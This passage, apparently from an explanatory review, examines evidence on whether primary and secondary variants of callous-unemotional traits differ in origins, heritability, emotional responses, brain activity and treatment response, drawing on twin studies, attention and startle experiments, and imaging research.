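| Colleges and charity: anxious only | 11.0 | 8.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 |
| Conduct disorder: callous, calm | 8.8 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| Conduct disorder: callous, anxious | 9.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
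| Conduct disorder: anxious only | 10.3 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| Typically developing | 6.4 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

The European study compared groups of 62 and 42 people, which gave it at best a 70% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. It could easily have missed a modest difference, but it would very probably have detected one as large as that among the college and charity youths.

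The studies may disagree partly because they measured anxiety differently. In the smaller study, young people rated both their own anxiety and their childhoods, and someone with a gloomy outlook might rate both worse. The European researchers also asked a caregiver about the young person's anxiety.

Todorov and colleagues also sorted the 885 youths by CU traits and maltreatment, leaving out anxiety. They found only two groups, both with high maltreatment but with different levels of CU traits. All 195 primary youths were in the group with high CU traits, along with 67 of the 102 secondary ones. Researchers who define the secondary variant by trauma therefore aren't studying the same people as those who define it by anxiety.

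Parenting didn't separate the variants either. Parents supervised both callous groups less closely than they did the other youths with conduct disorder, and the primary group had the least involved parents. Distant parenting may contribute to primary callousness, or parents may withdraw from a child who shows them no affection.

### Memory and reverse causation

In 25 of the 29 studies in the 2023 meta-analysis, young people described their own past maltreatment, and only one study followed people over time. People who remember being abused are often not the same people whose abuse was recorded at the time. Someone like Ben might also deny that he was beaten.

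Faulty memory probably doesn't explain the overall correlation, which was about the same in studies that relied entirely on self-report (0.24) as in studies that also used other sources (0.22). But memory could still distort the comparison between variants if anxious people remember or report their childhoods differently from calm people.

The child's behaviour could also have led to at least some of the maltreatment, since both fearless and highly sensitive children can provoke harsher parenting.

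Genes can also create a correlation between maltreatment and callousness. A father with little empathy may hit his son and also pass on genes that make the son callous. The son might then have been callous even if nobody had hit him. Ben's stepfather isn't a blood relative, so he can't have passed such genes on to Ben, but most studies of maltreatment don't separate parents from step-parents.

The best evidence that early care affects callousness comes from a randomized trial that began in Romania in 2001. The researchers selected 136 children, with an average age of 22 months, from six institutions in Bucharest. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, they drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to trained foster families and which would stay in institutional care.

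Pasalich and colleagues found that average CU scores at age 12 didn't differ significantly, but the children assigned to institutional care were 7.2 times more likely to score above a cut-off for high CU traits. Among boys, the benefit of foster care seemed to depend on how well caregivers had responded to the child's distress at 42 months, not on how warm they were.

The children were assigned to foster families at random, so genes and difficult behaviour are unlikely to explain the result. However, the result depends on using a cut-off. Another study, of children adopted from Romanian institutions, found no significant relationship between how long they had spent there and their later CU traits. The trial also concerned severe neglect, and its reported results don't separate calm children from anxious ones. It supports the idea that callousness can be partly acquired, but not that only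 anxious people acquire it.

### How twin studies work

Twin studies estimate genetic influence without identifying particular genes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in their CU traits than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason. This assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect these traits.

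Researchers divide the differences between children into three parts. The genetic part (A), expressed as a share of all the differences, is called heritability. The shared environment (C) is anything other than genes that makes twins in the same family alike. The nonshared environment (E) is anything that makes them differ, such as having different friends, and includes measurement error.

The twins' correlations give a rough estimate of each part:

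A = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

C = identical twins' correlation − A

E = 1 − identical twins' correlation

In Tomlinson and colleagues' study of 13,486 British twins, CU traits correlated at 0.65 between identical twins and 0.37 between fraternal twins. The formulas give 0.56 for genes, 0.09 for the shared environment and 0.35 for the nonshared environment. Their statistical model gave similar figures of 0.59, 0.07 and 0.34.

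Heritability describes differences within a population. A heritability of 0.59 doesn't mean that 59% of Adam's callousness came from his genes, and it can't show whether Ben would have been callous without the beatings.

Abuse can count as either shared or nonshared environment. If a stepfather beats both twins and both become equally callous, the abuse has made them more alike, so it counts as shared. It counts as nonshared only if he singles out one twin or if the same treatment affects them differently.

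Twin studies can count some effects of abuse as genetic. Suppose harsh parenting makes children callous only if they have inherited a sensitive temperament, as Kimonis proposes. In a harsh home, identical twins will turn out alike because either both are sensitive or neither is. Fraternal twins will more often differ. A twin study would then find high heritability, even though none of the children would have become callous in a kinder home.

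### Callous seven-year-olds with and without anxiety

In *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds*, Humayun, Kahn and colleagues (2013) compared heritability in the two groups. They used part of the same British cohort, but relied on teachers' ratings. They selected children in the top 10% for CU traits, then separated the 119 who were also in the top 10% for anxiety from the 627 who weren't.

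The study used DeFries-Fulker analysis, which estimates heritability from the scores of the selected children's twins. Less anxious callous children with an identical twin had CU scores that averaged 1.96 standard deviations above the population average. Their twins averaged 1.42 standard deviations above the average, about 73% as far. For fraternal twins, the figure was only 35%. Doubling the difference between 0.73 and 0.35 gives a heritability of 0.76, close to the 0.75 from the full analysis.

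| Callous children | Identical twins' scores, relative to theirs | Fraternal twins' scores, relative to theirs | Heritability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without high anxiety (627) | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| With high anxiety (119) | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.33 to 0.95 |

The two heritabilities aren't reliably different. The interval for the anxious group is so wide that genes could matter just as much in both groups, or less than half as much in the anxious one. But, as Kimonis concluded, the result counts against the idea that genes contribute little to callousness in anxious children.

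Parents had described their discipline when the twins were four, so their reports don't depend on the children's memories. They reported harsher discipline for the calm callous children than for children without high CU traits, but not for the anxious callous children. This is the opposite of what the two-route view would suggest, although the difference between the two callous groups wasn't significant. The scale had only two items, one about smacking and one about shouting or telling off, so it couldn't identify serious abuse.

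Humayun and colleagues think their sample probably included few badly abused children. Only about 1% of the children had both high CU traits and high anxiety, a far smaller share than in studies of detained adolescents. The secondary variant might be too rare in an ordinary population for this study to detect, or it might usually develop after age seven.

They also suggest that some callous children may become anxious because of the trouble their behaviour causes. At seven, the anxious callous children had more conduct problems than the calm ones and got on worse with other children. A boy who hits his classmates might well start to worry when they avoid him. His anxiety would then be a result of his callous behaviour, and wouldn't show that the callousness had a different cause.

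### How heritability changes with anxiety

Tomlinson and colleagues tested whether the influences on CU traits changed gradually as anxiety rose, rather than dividing children into calm and anxious groups. They did this first with the American twins, who came from poorer neighbourhoods in Michigan, then with the British ones.

Anxiety, M, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest score in the sample. A simplified version of the model, called the AE model, leaves out the shared environment. For the British twins, the strengths of the two remaining influences, called paths, were:

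Genetic path = 0.87 − 0.22M

Nonshared path = 0.34 + 0.87M

Squaring each path gives the amount of variation it produces, and heritability is the genetic variation divided by the total. At M = 0.25, for example, the genetic path is 0.815 and the nonshared path is about 0.56. Their squares are about 0.66 and 0.31, so heritability is 0.66 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.68.

| Anxiety (M) | Genetic variation | Nonshared variation | Heritability |
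|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.46 | 0.22 |

Most of the fall in heritability from 0.87 to 0.22 comes from an increase in nonshared variation rather than a weakening of genetic influence, so it supports the two-route view less strongly than it appears to. If the genetic path stayed at 0.87 and only the nonshared path changed, heritability would fall to 0.34. If only the genetic path changed, heritability would fall no further than 0.79.

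In this model, anxious children vary much more in callousness than calm children do, mostly for reasons their twins don't share. The two groups are about equally callous on average, since anxiety and CU traits were almost uncorrelated in the British sample (r = −0.03).

In the Michigan data, nonshared influences again rose with anxiety. Genetic influences appeared to fall, but the change wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the analysis with general behaviour problems in place of CU traits, they found no such pattern, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect bad behaviour in general.

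### Problems with the heritability result

The decline in genetic influence depends on leaving out the shared environment, or at least on assuming that its influence doesn't change with anxiety. When Tomlinson and colleagues let all three influences vary with anxiety in the British sample, the genetic path rose with anxiety (0.56 + 0.63M, where M is anxiety). In that model, heritability is about 0.29 at M = 0, 0.56 at M = 0.25 and 0.60 at M = 0.5.

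The researchers think this reversal is probably a statistical artefact, because the shared environment had so little influence overall that the model couldn't reliably estimate how it changed. They call the full model's better fit slight and not statistically significant, but its BIC is 118 points lower than the AE model's, which is a very large difference. The full model's estimates may indeed be unstable, but it is hard to be confident that genes matter less in anxious children when the best-fitting model gives the opposite result.

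The increase in nonshared influences is the more trustworthy finding because it appeared in both models, but its meaning is less clear. Nonshared variation includes measurement error, and the short British scale for CU traits had an internal consistency of only 0.56. Parents may also find anxious children harder to rate. When a withdrawn child ignores a crying sister, the parent has to guess whether the child is indifferent or overwhelmed. If parents make more mistakes with anxious children, nonshared variation will increase even if the children's experiences have no effect.

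The heritability of 0.22 is also less reliable than it looks. Few children have anxiety scores near the maximum, so the estimate at M = 1 depends heavily on the assumption that each path changes in a straight line with anxiety. The estimate of 0.68 at M = 0.25 is for a less extreme score and depends less on that assumption.

The most important gap is that neither sample had a measure of trauma. Nonshared influences could include a beating that only one twin received, but also an illness, a bad teacher or a falling-out with friends. If a violent parent treats both twins alike, much of the damage should appear as shared environmental influence, which was small overall in both samples.

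Better data on CU traits exist for the British twins. Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*, analysed parents' answers to the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits for 5,092 pairs at age 16. If this longer questionnaire also showed nonshared influences rising with anxiety, poor measurement at age seven would be a less likely explanation, though researchers would still need to know what had happened to the children.

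### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would follow twins from infancy. Parents, teachers and observers would rate the children, so the result wouldn't depend on one parent's impressions. Researchers would record maltreatment separately for each twin, using child-protection files and interviews as well as the twins' own accounts.

An ordinary birth cohort would include too few children who are both callous and anxious. If they make up only about 1% of children, as in Humayun and colleagues' sample, a cohort of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them, and even fewer whose twins had been treated differently. The researchers would have to recruit many extra families already known to child-protection services. They would also have a duty to report abuse and help the children, which might change the outcomes they were studying.

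The most useful pairs would be identical twins of whom only one was seriously maltreated. Suppose Ben had an identical twin who grew up with an aunt while Ben stayed with his stepfather, who beat him. If both boys cared about other people at four, but only Ben was callous and anxious at fifteen, the beatings would be the likely cause. If both were callous but only Ben was anxious, the beatings would explain his anxiety but not his callousness.

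## Whether the two groups respond differently to emotion

A twin study of that kind would take at least fifteen years, whereas an emotion experiment takes an afternoon. Psychologists can show Adam and Ben the same picture of a crying child and measure each man's response. If Adam barely responds and Ben responds as other people do, something different has gone wrong in each of them, whatever the original cause.

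But responding to someone's distress involves several steps. When the neighbour cried out, a caring person would have noticed, recognised that she was in pain, felt bad, and let go of her arm. A failure at any of these steps could leave her with a broken wrist. A man absorbed in looking for her purse might not notice the cry, while another might hear it and take it for anger. A third might know she was in pain and feel nothing. A fourth might feel terrible and hit her to make the noise stop.

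Most experiments test no more than one of these steps. Some of the best known test none, because they measure how people respond to threats to themselves.

### Lykken's maze

David Lykken's 1957 study was the first experiment to compare calm offenders with anxious ones. His primary group consisted of inmates who fitted Cleckley's criteria. A second, "neurotic" group also had a diagnosis of psychopathy but didn't fit those criteria in important respects. He compared both groups with people who weren't psychopathic.

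One of Lykken's tasks used classical conditioning. If a signal repeatedly comes just before an electric shock, most people soon begin to sweat at the signal alone. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes can detect it. *SPR Award, 1998* (Fowles, 1998), a citation for a prize that Lykken won, recounts that the psychopaths sweated less than other people while they waited for the shock.

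For the other task, Lykken built a "mental maze" out of parts from a pinball machine. It had 20 steps, with a choice of four levers at each. One lever moved the person to the next step. The other three were wrong, and one of them also gave a shock. The obvious task was to learn the correct route, but people could also learn to avoid the levers that gave shocks.

A man who ignores the shocks should get one for about every third mistake, or about 30 shocks in 90 mistakes. A man who learns to avoid them might make the same 90 mistakes and get only 20 shocks. Psychologists call this kind of learning passive avoidance, because the person escapes punishment by not doing something.

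All three groups learned the route equally well, but the primary psychopaths were worse than both other groups at avoiding the shocks. A diagnosis of psychopathy wasn't enough to predict this problem, since the neurotic psychopaths didn't share it.

It is less clear that Lykken's two groups match the modern variants. According to Fowles, Lykken thought the anxiety questionnaires of his day really measured neuroticism, so he wrote his own, focused on what anxiety makes people do. Scores on it were more closely related to weak sweating before a shock than scores on a standard anxiety scale. Later work suggests that the trait he had in mind, a readiness to hold back and avoid harm, has little to do with how often someone feels distressed. Modern researchers usually separate the variants by distress and worry, so they may be dividing people by a different trait. Still, when Newman, Widom and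 Nathan (1985) divided psychopathic people by trait anxiety, the calm ones again did worse at passive avoidance than the anxious ones.

Schmauk (1970) repeated Lykken's maze with three different punishments: a shock, the experimenter saying "wrong", and the loss of some quarters. Primary psychopaths were poor at avoiding the shock and the disapproval, and sweated little beforehand. When they stood to lose money, they did sweat beforehand, and they learned almost as well as the comparison group. So Adam may be able to learn from a punishment he minds, but he may not mind another person's disapproval.

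These experiments do not directly test concern for others. In Lykken's maze, the person pulling the levers is the one who gets hurt, and someone could care little about his own pain but still hate to see anyone else suffer.

### Noticing distress

Psychologists often use the dot-probe task to test whether people notice distress. *Emotional attentional capture in children with conduct problems* describes a version that Kimonis and colleagues used with children. Two pictures, such as a crying child and some books, appear briefly, one above the other. The pictures disappear, an asterisk appears where one of them had been, and the child being tested indicates whether the asterisk is at the top or the bottom.

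The pictures are irrelevant to the task, but they affect how fast children respond. If a boy's attention has gone to the crying child, he will respond faster when the asterisk appears there. Suppose he takes 480 milliseconds when the asterisk replaces the crying child and 500 when it replaces the books. The 20-millisecond difference measures how strongly the distress drew his attention. Other pairs include an attacking dog or a kitten, so researchers can check whether a child overlooks distress in particular or emotional pictures in general.

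Distress pictures sped up responses less in children who were both aggressive and high in psychopathic traits than in children who were low in both. The groups did not differ in this way for the other kinds of picture. Kimonis and colleagues later found a similar pattern for distress in incarcerated young people who were aggressive and high in CU traits.

Neither of these studies separated the two variants, but Kimonis and colleagues did so in 2012 with incarcerated adolescent boys. Boys with the primary variant showed the reduced attention to distress that researchers had come to expect, while those with the secondary variant paid significantly more attention to it than the primary group did.

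This is some of the best evidence for the two-route view, because the pictures show other people suffering and a boy can't easily fake a difference of a few milliseconds. It suggests that Adam's failure, unlike Ben's, begins at the first step.

However, anxious people tend to look out for anything unpleasant, and a crying child is unpleasant, so Ben may attend to the child the same way he attends to the dog. Comparing him with boys who are equally anxious but not callous would help. If Ben attends to distress less than they do, he has a milder version of Adam's problem, and his anxiety is hiding it.

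### Recognising what someone feels

Someone who notices a face can still misread it. *In the eyes of the beholder*, a study of gaze and facial expressions in the two variants, points out that a person who misses or misreads social cues will also misjudge what other people intend. Ben, who grew up needing to know when his stepfather was about to hit him, might see anger in a face that shows pain.

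Little evidence exists on whether either variant has trouble at this step. *Primary and Secondary Variants of Psychopathic Traits in at-Risk Youth* (Metcalf, Dickerson and colleagues, 2020) studied 167 young people with an average age of nearly 15. None had yet come to official attention as antisocial, but some had documented histories of maltreatment. It found a primary group, with high psychopathic traits but low anxiety and trauma, and a secondary group that was high on all three. Most of the secondary group had documented maltreatment, which is better evidence of trauma than memories alone.

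The young people also answered questions about their empathy. The primary group reported somewhat lower cognitive empathy than young people with low psychopathic traits. All the groups reported similar levels of affective (emotional) empathy.

The primary group reported being slightly weak at understanding other people, but not at feeling for them. This is almost the reverse of what the two-route view predicts, since Adam is supposed to understand people well and feel nothing for them. If taken at face value, the result would be a serious problem for the theory of the primary route.

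Young people who scored high on psychopathic traits reported as much affective empathy as those who scored low. This is odd, because lack of empathy is one of those traits, and there are good reasons not to take the result at face value. Metcalf and colleagues also measured traits such as impulsiveness and grandiosity, so some high scorers may not have been especially callous. And a young person who has rarely felt moved by anyone may not realise that other people feel more. When Adam answers a question about whether other people's feelings affect him, he can compare only with his own experience.

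Ben may have more trouble recognising his own feelings than other people's. In Cecil and colleagues' study of college students and charity clients, the anxious callous youths were more irritable than the calm callous ones and found it harder to identify their emotions. Psychologists call this difficulty alexithymia, and the scale included statements such as "when I am upset, I don't know if I am sad, frightened, or angry". If Ben can't tell whether he is frightened or angry when someone cries, he will probably also find it hard to recognise that he feels pity.

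### The body's response

Bodily measures avoid some of the problems with questionnaires, because a person can't simply report a different heart rate. But they can be hard to interpret, since a pounding heart can come from sympathy, fear or irritation.

A sudden noise makes people blink, and most blink harder if they are looking at something threatening. Kimonis and colleagues measured this startle reflex in incarcerated, aggressive adolescent boys. Threatening pictures increased the reflex more in boys with the secondary variant than in those with the primary variant, who showed the weak increase that researchers often find in psychopathic people.

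Kimonis treats startle as a sign of how someone responds to an immediate threat, so this result is consistent with Adam being less easily frightened than Ben. It is little evidence of whether either of them cares when someone else is frightened.

A weak skin conductance response may not be specific to emotion. In *Autonomic reactivity to sensory stimulation in psychopathic, neurotic, and normal juvenile delinquents*, Borkovec played 21 tones to 19 psychopathic, 21 neurotic and 26 other delinquents. The psychopathic group sweated significantly less at the first tone. Their heart rates also changed less, but not significantly. Because the tones were neither threatening nor social, the psychopathic boys may have been less responsive to stimuli in general. Borkovec also classified the boys with a behaviour checklist that could count a boy as neurotic without his being callous, so the neurotic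 group may have included boys without secondary psychopathy.

At least two experiments measured sweating before another person got a shock. Hare and Craigen (1974) tested prisoners, and Sutker (1970) tested people outside institutions who had a diagnosis of antisocial personality. In both experiments, psychopaths didn't show the usual sweating response just before the other person's shock. These experiments are much closer to what happened in the neighbour's house. Repeating them with calm psychopaths, anxious psychopaths and anxious people who aren't callous would teach us more about the two routes than most research on fear has.

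Small samples make all these results less certain. With 15 people in each group, a study has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so studies this small miss many real differences. They also exaggerate the differences they find, because an observed difference must be at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant.

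### The amygdala

Brain-imaging researchers have concentrated on the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain that helps people detect threats and other things that matter to them. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain-cell activity. Researchers typically show people in the scanner frightened faces and other faces, then compare the amygdala's responses.

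Meffert and colleagues found that the relationship between callous-unemotional traits and the right amygdala's response depended on trauma. According to Kimonis, callous young people who had experienced high maltreatment responded more strongly to frightened faces than those who had experienced little, who showed the weak response typical of psychopathy research. Alongside this finding, Kimonis cites a study of volunteers by Sethi and colleagues (2018).

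Dugré and Potvin (2023), in *Functional Connectivity of the Nucleus Accumbens across Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits*, cite both studies, and one by Fanti and colleagues, as showing consistent differences between the variants in the amygdala while people process fear. In all three studies, the researchers chose the amygdala in advance, which makes a real difference there easier to detect but leaves open whether the variants differ more elsewhere in the brain.

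The agreement between these studies is encouraging, but their results could also be explained without two routes. Dugré and Potvin note that psychopathic traits go with a weaker amygdala response and anxiety with a stronger one. If the two effects simply add up, they will cancel out in an anxious callous person, whose amygdala response will look normal.

Suppose calm people who aren't callous average 100 on some measure of the amygdala's response, callousness lowers the response by 20, and anxiety raises it by 20:

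| Group | If the two effects add up | If Ben's response to distress is intact |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, not callous | 100 | 100 |
| Calm, callous (Adam) | 80 | 80 |
| Anxious, not callous | 120 | 120 |
| Anxious, callous (Ben) | 100 | 120 |

In the middle column, Adam and Ben have the same deficit. Ben's response is as far below that of other anxious people as Adam's is below that of other calm people. A researcher who compared Ben only with Adam and ordinary volunteers would still conclude that Ben's response was normal. To see the deficit, the researcher would have to compare Ben with anxious people who aren't callous, a group many studies leave out.

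Meffert and colleagues found that the effect of CU traits on the amygdala's response changed with trauma, which counts against the effects of CU traits and trauma simply adding together. If they did, CU traits would lower the response by the same amount whatever a person's history. This is better evidence for two routes than a difference between two group averages. However, the study defined its groups by maltreatment, and such groups don't contain the same people as groups defined by anxiety.

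A strong amygdala response to a frightened face may also reflect alarm rather than sympathy, because the face can mean either that the other person needs help or that there is something nearby to be afraid of. A boy with a violent stepfather may think of the danger first.

### A search beyond the amygdala

Dugré and Potvin studied the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation and reward. It is relevant because being kind to someone has to feel worth doing. They had usable scans from 1,416 children and young people in New York, and enough questionnaire data on 1,315 of them to look for the two variants.

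The researchers used parents' answers about CU traits and anxiety to sort the participants by latent profile analysis. With the total CU score, they found a typical group, an anxious group, and a small group high in both CU traits and anxiety, but no primary group. When they replaced the total with the 11 items on callousness, they found four groups: 73.6% of participants were typical, 12.5% anxious, 10.4% primary and 3.5% secondary. Whether a primary group appeared therefore depended on which CU items they counted. The secondary group contained only about 46 people, even in such a large study.

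Participants looked at a cross in the scanner for about ten minutes, with no other task, while the researchers measured functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in two parts of the brain rises and falls together. Dugré and Potvin expected, but did not find, a weaker connection in the primary group between the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people weigh choices.

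The groups also did not differ anywhere else in the brain once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because a scan covers a huge number of points. In 100,000 independent tests with a one-in-a-thousand threshold, about 100 results would pass by chance alone.

Some differences did appear under a looser threshold. In the secondary group, the nucleus accumbens had a weaker connection with the posterior insula, which receives signals from inside the body, and a stronger one with an area involved in planning movements. The primary group had a stronger connection with part of the temporal lobe that other researchers have linked to moral reasoning and understanding other people. These results need replication before anyone uses them to claim that Ben is cut off from his bodily feelings, and a scan of someone looking at a cross can't show how they respond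 to a person in pain.

The rest of the brain-imaging literature gives little reason to expect easy replication. *What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?* (Dolan, 2026) describes Philip Deming and Clare Shaffer's review of more than 20 years of MRI research on psychopathy. They think the root problem may lie in how the brain senses and regulates the heart, lungs and other organs, and that lack of empathy may follow from this. But Deming says findings on psychopathy are "all over the map" and that studies usually fail to replicate one another. One may find low activity in a region where another finds high activity.

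Deming and Shaffer's explanation is that brains can produce the same behaviour in different ways, so averages across people may mean little. Defenders of the two-route view could again respond that the studies mixed calm and anxious psychopaths. But that response could excuse any awkward result unless researchers show that separating the variants makes the findings agree.

### Whether fear separates the variants

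Fear has been studied for much longer than sympathy, but the evidence that the two groups differ in it is still tentative. Hofmann and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in which people reported their own fear or anxiety. They found some evidence that both are weaker in primary psychopathy, while people with secondary psychopathy seem to experience them fairly normally. They caution against firm conclusions because the studies measured fear and anxiety in so many different ways.

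Comparing Adam with Ben is also difficult because, in most of these studies, "primary" and "secondary" refer to PCL-R factors or questionnaire scales, not to calm and anxious groups of callous people. *Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits in Community Youths* cites the review's conclusion to support the idea that the primary variant has unusual fear responses. The idea may be right, but the review is only indirect evidence for it.

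Results conflicted even between studies that used versions of the same psychopathy questionnaire. Burns and colleagues gave a revised version of the Levenson scales to 470 people and found that "secondary" scores correlated at 0.69 with a general measure of trait anxiety. Hughes and colleagues gave the Levenson scales to 192 students and found that "secondary" scores correlated at −0.28 with an anxiety scale based on a theory of how people react to possible punishment. The different anxiety measures may explain the conflict, because an impulsive student could easily feel miserable much of the time and still not worry about consequences.

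Only three of the 17 studies measured both what people felt and how their bodies responded. All three found at least partial evidence that psychopathic people can feel fear:

- Patrick and colleagues asked 54 male prisoners to imagine frightening scenes. The groups reported similar fear, but the more antisocial men's bodies responded less, most clearly in their heart rates.
- Pham and colleagues showed film clips to 14 psychopathic prisoners and 16 others. Both groups reported similar feelings, although the frightening clips produced a mixture of emotions rather than plain fear.
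- Thomson and colleagues gave 103 students a virtual-reality headset and a short horror video. The bodies of students with high Factor 1 scores responded less, and these students felt happier and less sad afterwards than others did.

Two other studies of students also found that those with more psychopathic traits reacted to frightening material more positively or less negatively. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people high in primary psychopathy may enjoy what they feel when they face a threat, rather than feel nothing. For instance, Adam might get a jolt as he talks his way past a locked door and enjoy it. No study in the review tested this idea in people with very high psychopathy scores, such as prisoners.

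The review therefore can't show whether the variants differ in fear. They do differ in anxiety, but researchers use anxiety to define them. The best evidence on fear still comes from Lykken's maze experiment and the startle experiment, which both directly compared calm psychopathic people with anxious ones.

### From feeling to action

If Ben notices distress and his body reacts to it, his callous behaviour needs another explanation. He may feel upset without feeling sympathy. Psychologists distinguish sympathy, or concern for the other person, from personal distress, an unpleasant feeling that the observer wants to escape. A parent who can't bear a baby's crying may pick the baby up or slam the door. Ben could respond strongly to his neighbour's cry and want only to make it stop.

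The results on aggression are compatible with this. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, the secondary group reported more aggression than both the primary group and the young people with low psychopathic traits. This was true of reactive aggression, which is a response to provocation, and proactive aggression, which people use to get something they want. Personal distress could help explain reactive aggression, but it doesn't explain proactive aggression, such as Ben planning to rob an old woman.

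Adam may have a different problem at this step. Dugré and Potvin cite work by Koenigs and colleagues suggesting that people with the primary variant, but not the secondary one, fail to use social and emotional information when they make decisions. In moral dilemmas, their choices may resemble those of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who are unusually willing to accept harm to one person for a better overall result. But this could also follow from a failure at an earlier step, because if Adam feels nothing at the thought of hurting someone, he has no feeling to take into account.

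People's choices in written dilemmas are also a poor guide to what they would do for someone in front of them. A better experiment would let participants give up money or time to spare another person some discomfort, and measure their attention and bodily responses as they decided. It could show whether a callous person felt moved but didn't act, or wasn't moved at all.

Taken step by step, the evidence on the two variants is uneven:

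| Step | Primary variant | Secondary variant | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing distress | Impaired in detained boys | Not impaired; more attentive than the primary variant | Comparisons with anxious people who aren't callous |
| Recognising it | Possibly slightly impaired, from self-report | No clear impairment in reading others; trouble identifying their own feelings | Face and voice tests that compare both variants |
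| Feeling moved | Probably impaired: a weak amygdala response to frightened faces, though self-reported empathy was normal | Bodily response not impaired, but it may be alarm rather than sympathy | Responses to another person's pain |
| Acting on it | Impaired in behaviour, perhaps only because of the earlier steps | Impaired in behaviour, for unknown reasons | Experiments with a real chance to help |

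The evidence is strongest for the first step and weakest for the last, where the harm is done. It is also clearer where Adam's problem lies than where Ben's does. Adam seems to fail at an early step, which could explain everything that follows. For Ben, the experiments have mostly ruled out steps where the problem might lie.

Larsen claims that psychopaths do as well as ordinary people on empathy tests. This fits the table's findings for the secondary variant better than those for the primary one. Metcalf and colleagues' finding on affective empathy supports the claim for both variants, but the attention and amygdala studies count against it for the primary variant.

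### Numbness in the secondary variant

The theory of emotional numbing creates a problem for all of this research. If Ben became callous by learning not to feel, he should respond weakly to other people's distress, as Adam does. But defenders of the two-route view also cite strong responses in the secondary variant as evidence that Ben's sensitivity is intact. If they can explain weak responses as numbness, no result could count against the theory.

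The two ideas could be compatible. Numbness might affect what Ben consciously feels but not his attention and reflexes, which would fit his trouble identifying his emotions. It might also come and go, so that he goes numb when his stepfather shouts but not when a psychologist shows him photographs. Both explanations are reasonable, but they lead to different predictions, and researchers would have to choose between them before seeing the results. If numbness affects only conscious feeling, boys in the secondary group should startle strongly but report feeling little. If it depends on the situation, their startle response should weaken when the experiment becomes more frightening.

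Numbness could also distort the comparison by putting people in the wrong group. A numb boy may honestly say that he doesn't worry much, and researchers will then count him as primary. His weak responses will lower the primary group's average, which will look like evidence of an inborn lack of response. The secondary group will contain only the maltreated boys who can still feel and report their anxiety. This would make the two groups look more different than the two routes are.

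Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring numbness and dissociation separately and by using records of maltreatment as well as anxiety scores. They could also start earlier. Very young children may be hard to sort into variants. *Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood* cites evidence that the two can be distinguished at age three, but also a recent study that could distinguish them only at school age. Without sorting the children, though, researchers could record how each one responds to another's crying, then wait to see who becomes callous. Ben cried easily until he was about nine. A psychologist who tested him at fourteen might have found a response as weak as Adam's, and would have needed a test from before he was nine to know that he had once responded more strongly and Adam never had.

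## Whether treatment and later conduct differ

If there are two routes to callousness, practice at noticing other people's distress should help Adam more, and treatment for trauma should help Ben more. If one treatment reduced both men's callousness equally, Ben's anxiety might mean only that he was more distressed than Adam or had more severe problems. But equal improvement wouldn't rule out two routes, because a broad programme might include something that helps each man.

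### Two questions about anxiety

Researchers often don't separate whether anxiety predicts how well people do in treatment from whether it changes which treatment works best for them. An anxious man might do badly in any treatment because he sleeps poorly and misses sessions. A clinic would want to know that, but it wouldn't be a reason to offer him a different treatment.

Here are some invented figures for how many points people's callousness scores fall after treatment:

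| Possibility | Group | Emotion training | Trauma treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety only predicts outcome | Calm | 8 | 8 |
| Anxiety only predicts outcome | Anxious | 4 | 4 |
| Anxiety changes which treatment works | Calm | 8 | 4 |
| Anxiety changes which treatment works | Anxious | 4 | 8 |

If a study gives everyone emotion training, it will show falls of 8 and 4 points in both cases. The two cases differ only in the trauma treatment column.

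Much of the research on callous adolescents has the same limitation. *Callous-Unemotional Traits Do Not Predict Functional Family Therapy Outcomes for Adolescents* (Thøgersen, Bjørnebekk and colleagues, 2021) followed 407 adolescents who all received the same family therapy, so it could test whether callous-unemotional (CU) traits predicted outcomes, but not whether they changed the therapy's effect. Testing that requires a comparison group. *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits*, a review, describes a trial by Fonagy and colleagues that compared usual services with multisystemic therapy, an intensive programme for antisocial adolescents and their families. High CU traits at the start didn't change the therapy's effect, although the therapy did worse than usual services among adolescents with low CU traits. The trial had the right design, but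 it tested the role of callousness rather than anxiety.

### Parent training in Sydney

*Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2023) compared how children with the two variants responded to treatment. The study included 45 children aged 3 to 7, 38 of them boys, at a university clinic in a fairly affluent part of Sydney. All had serious conduct problems and raised CU traits. The researchers put 17 children in the secondary group because their parents' answers placed them in the clinical range for anxiety, and the other 28 in the primary group. They didn't measure trauma.

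Every family was offered 21 one-hour sessions of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy, adapted for callous children. In the first seven sessions, therapists coached parents to be warm and responsive. The next seven covered discipline, combining calm time-outs with tokens for good behaviour. The last seven trained the child to notice and recognise other people's feelings, starting with photographs of faces and moving on to role play. Families who finished took about 36 weeks on average.

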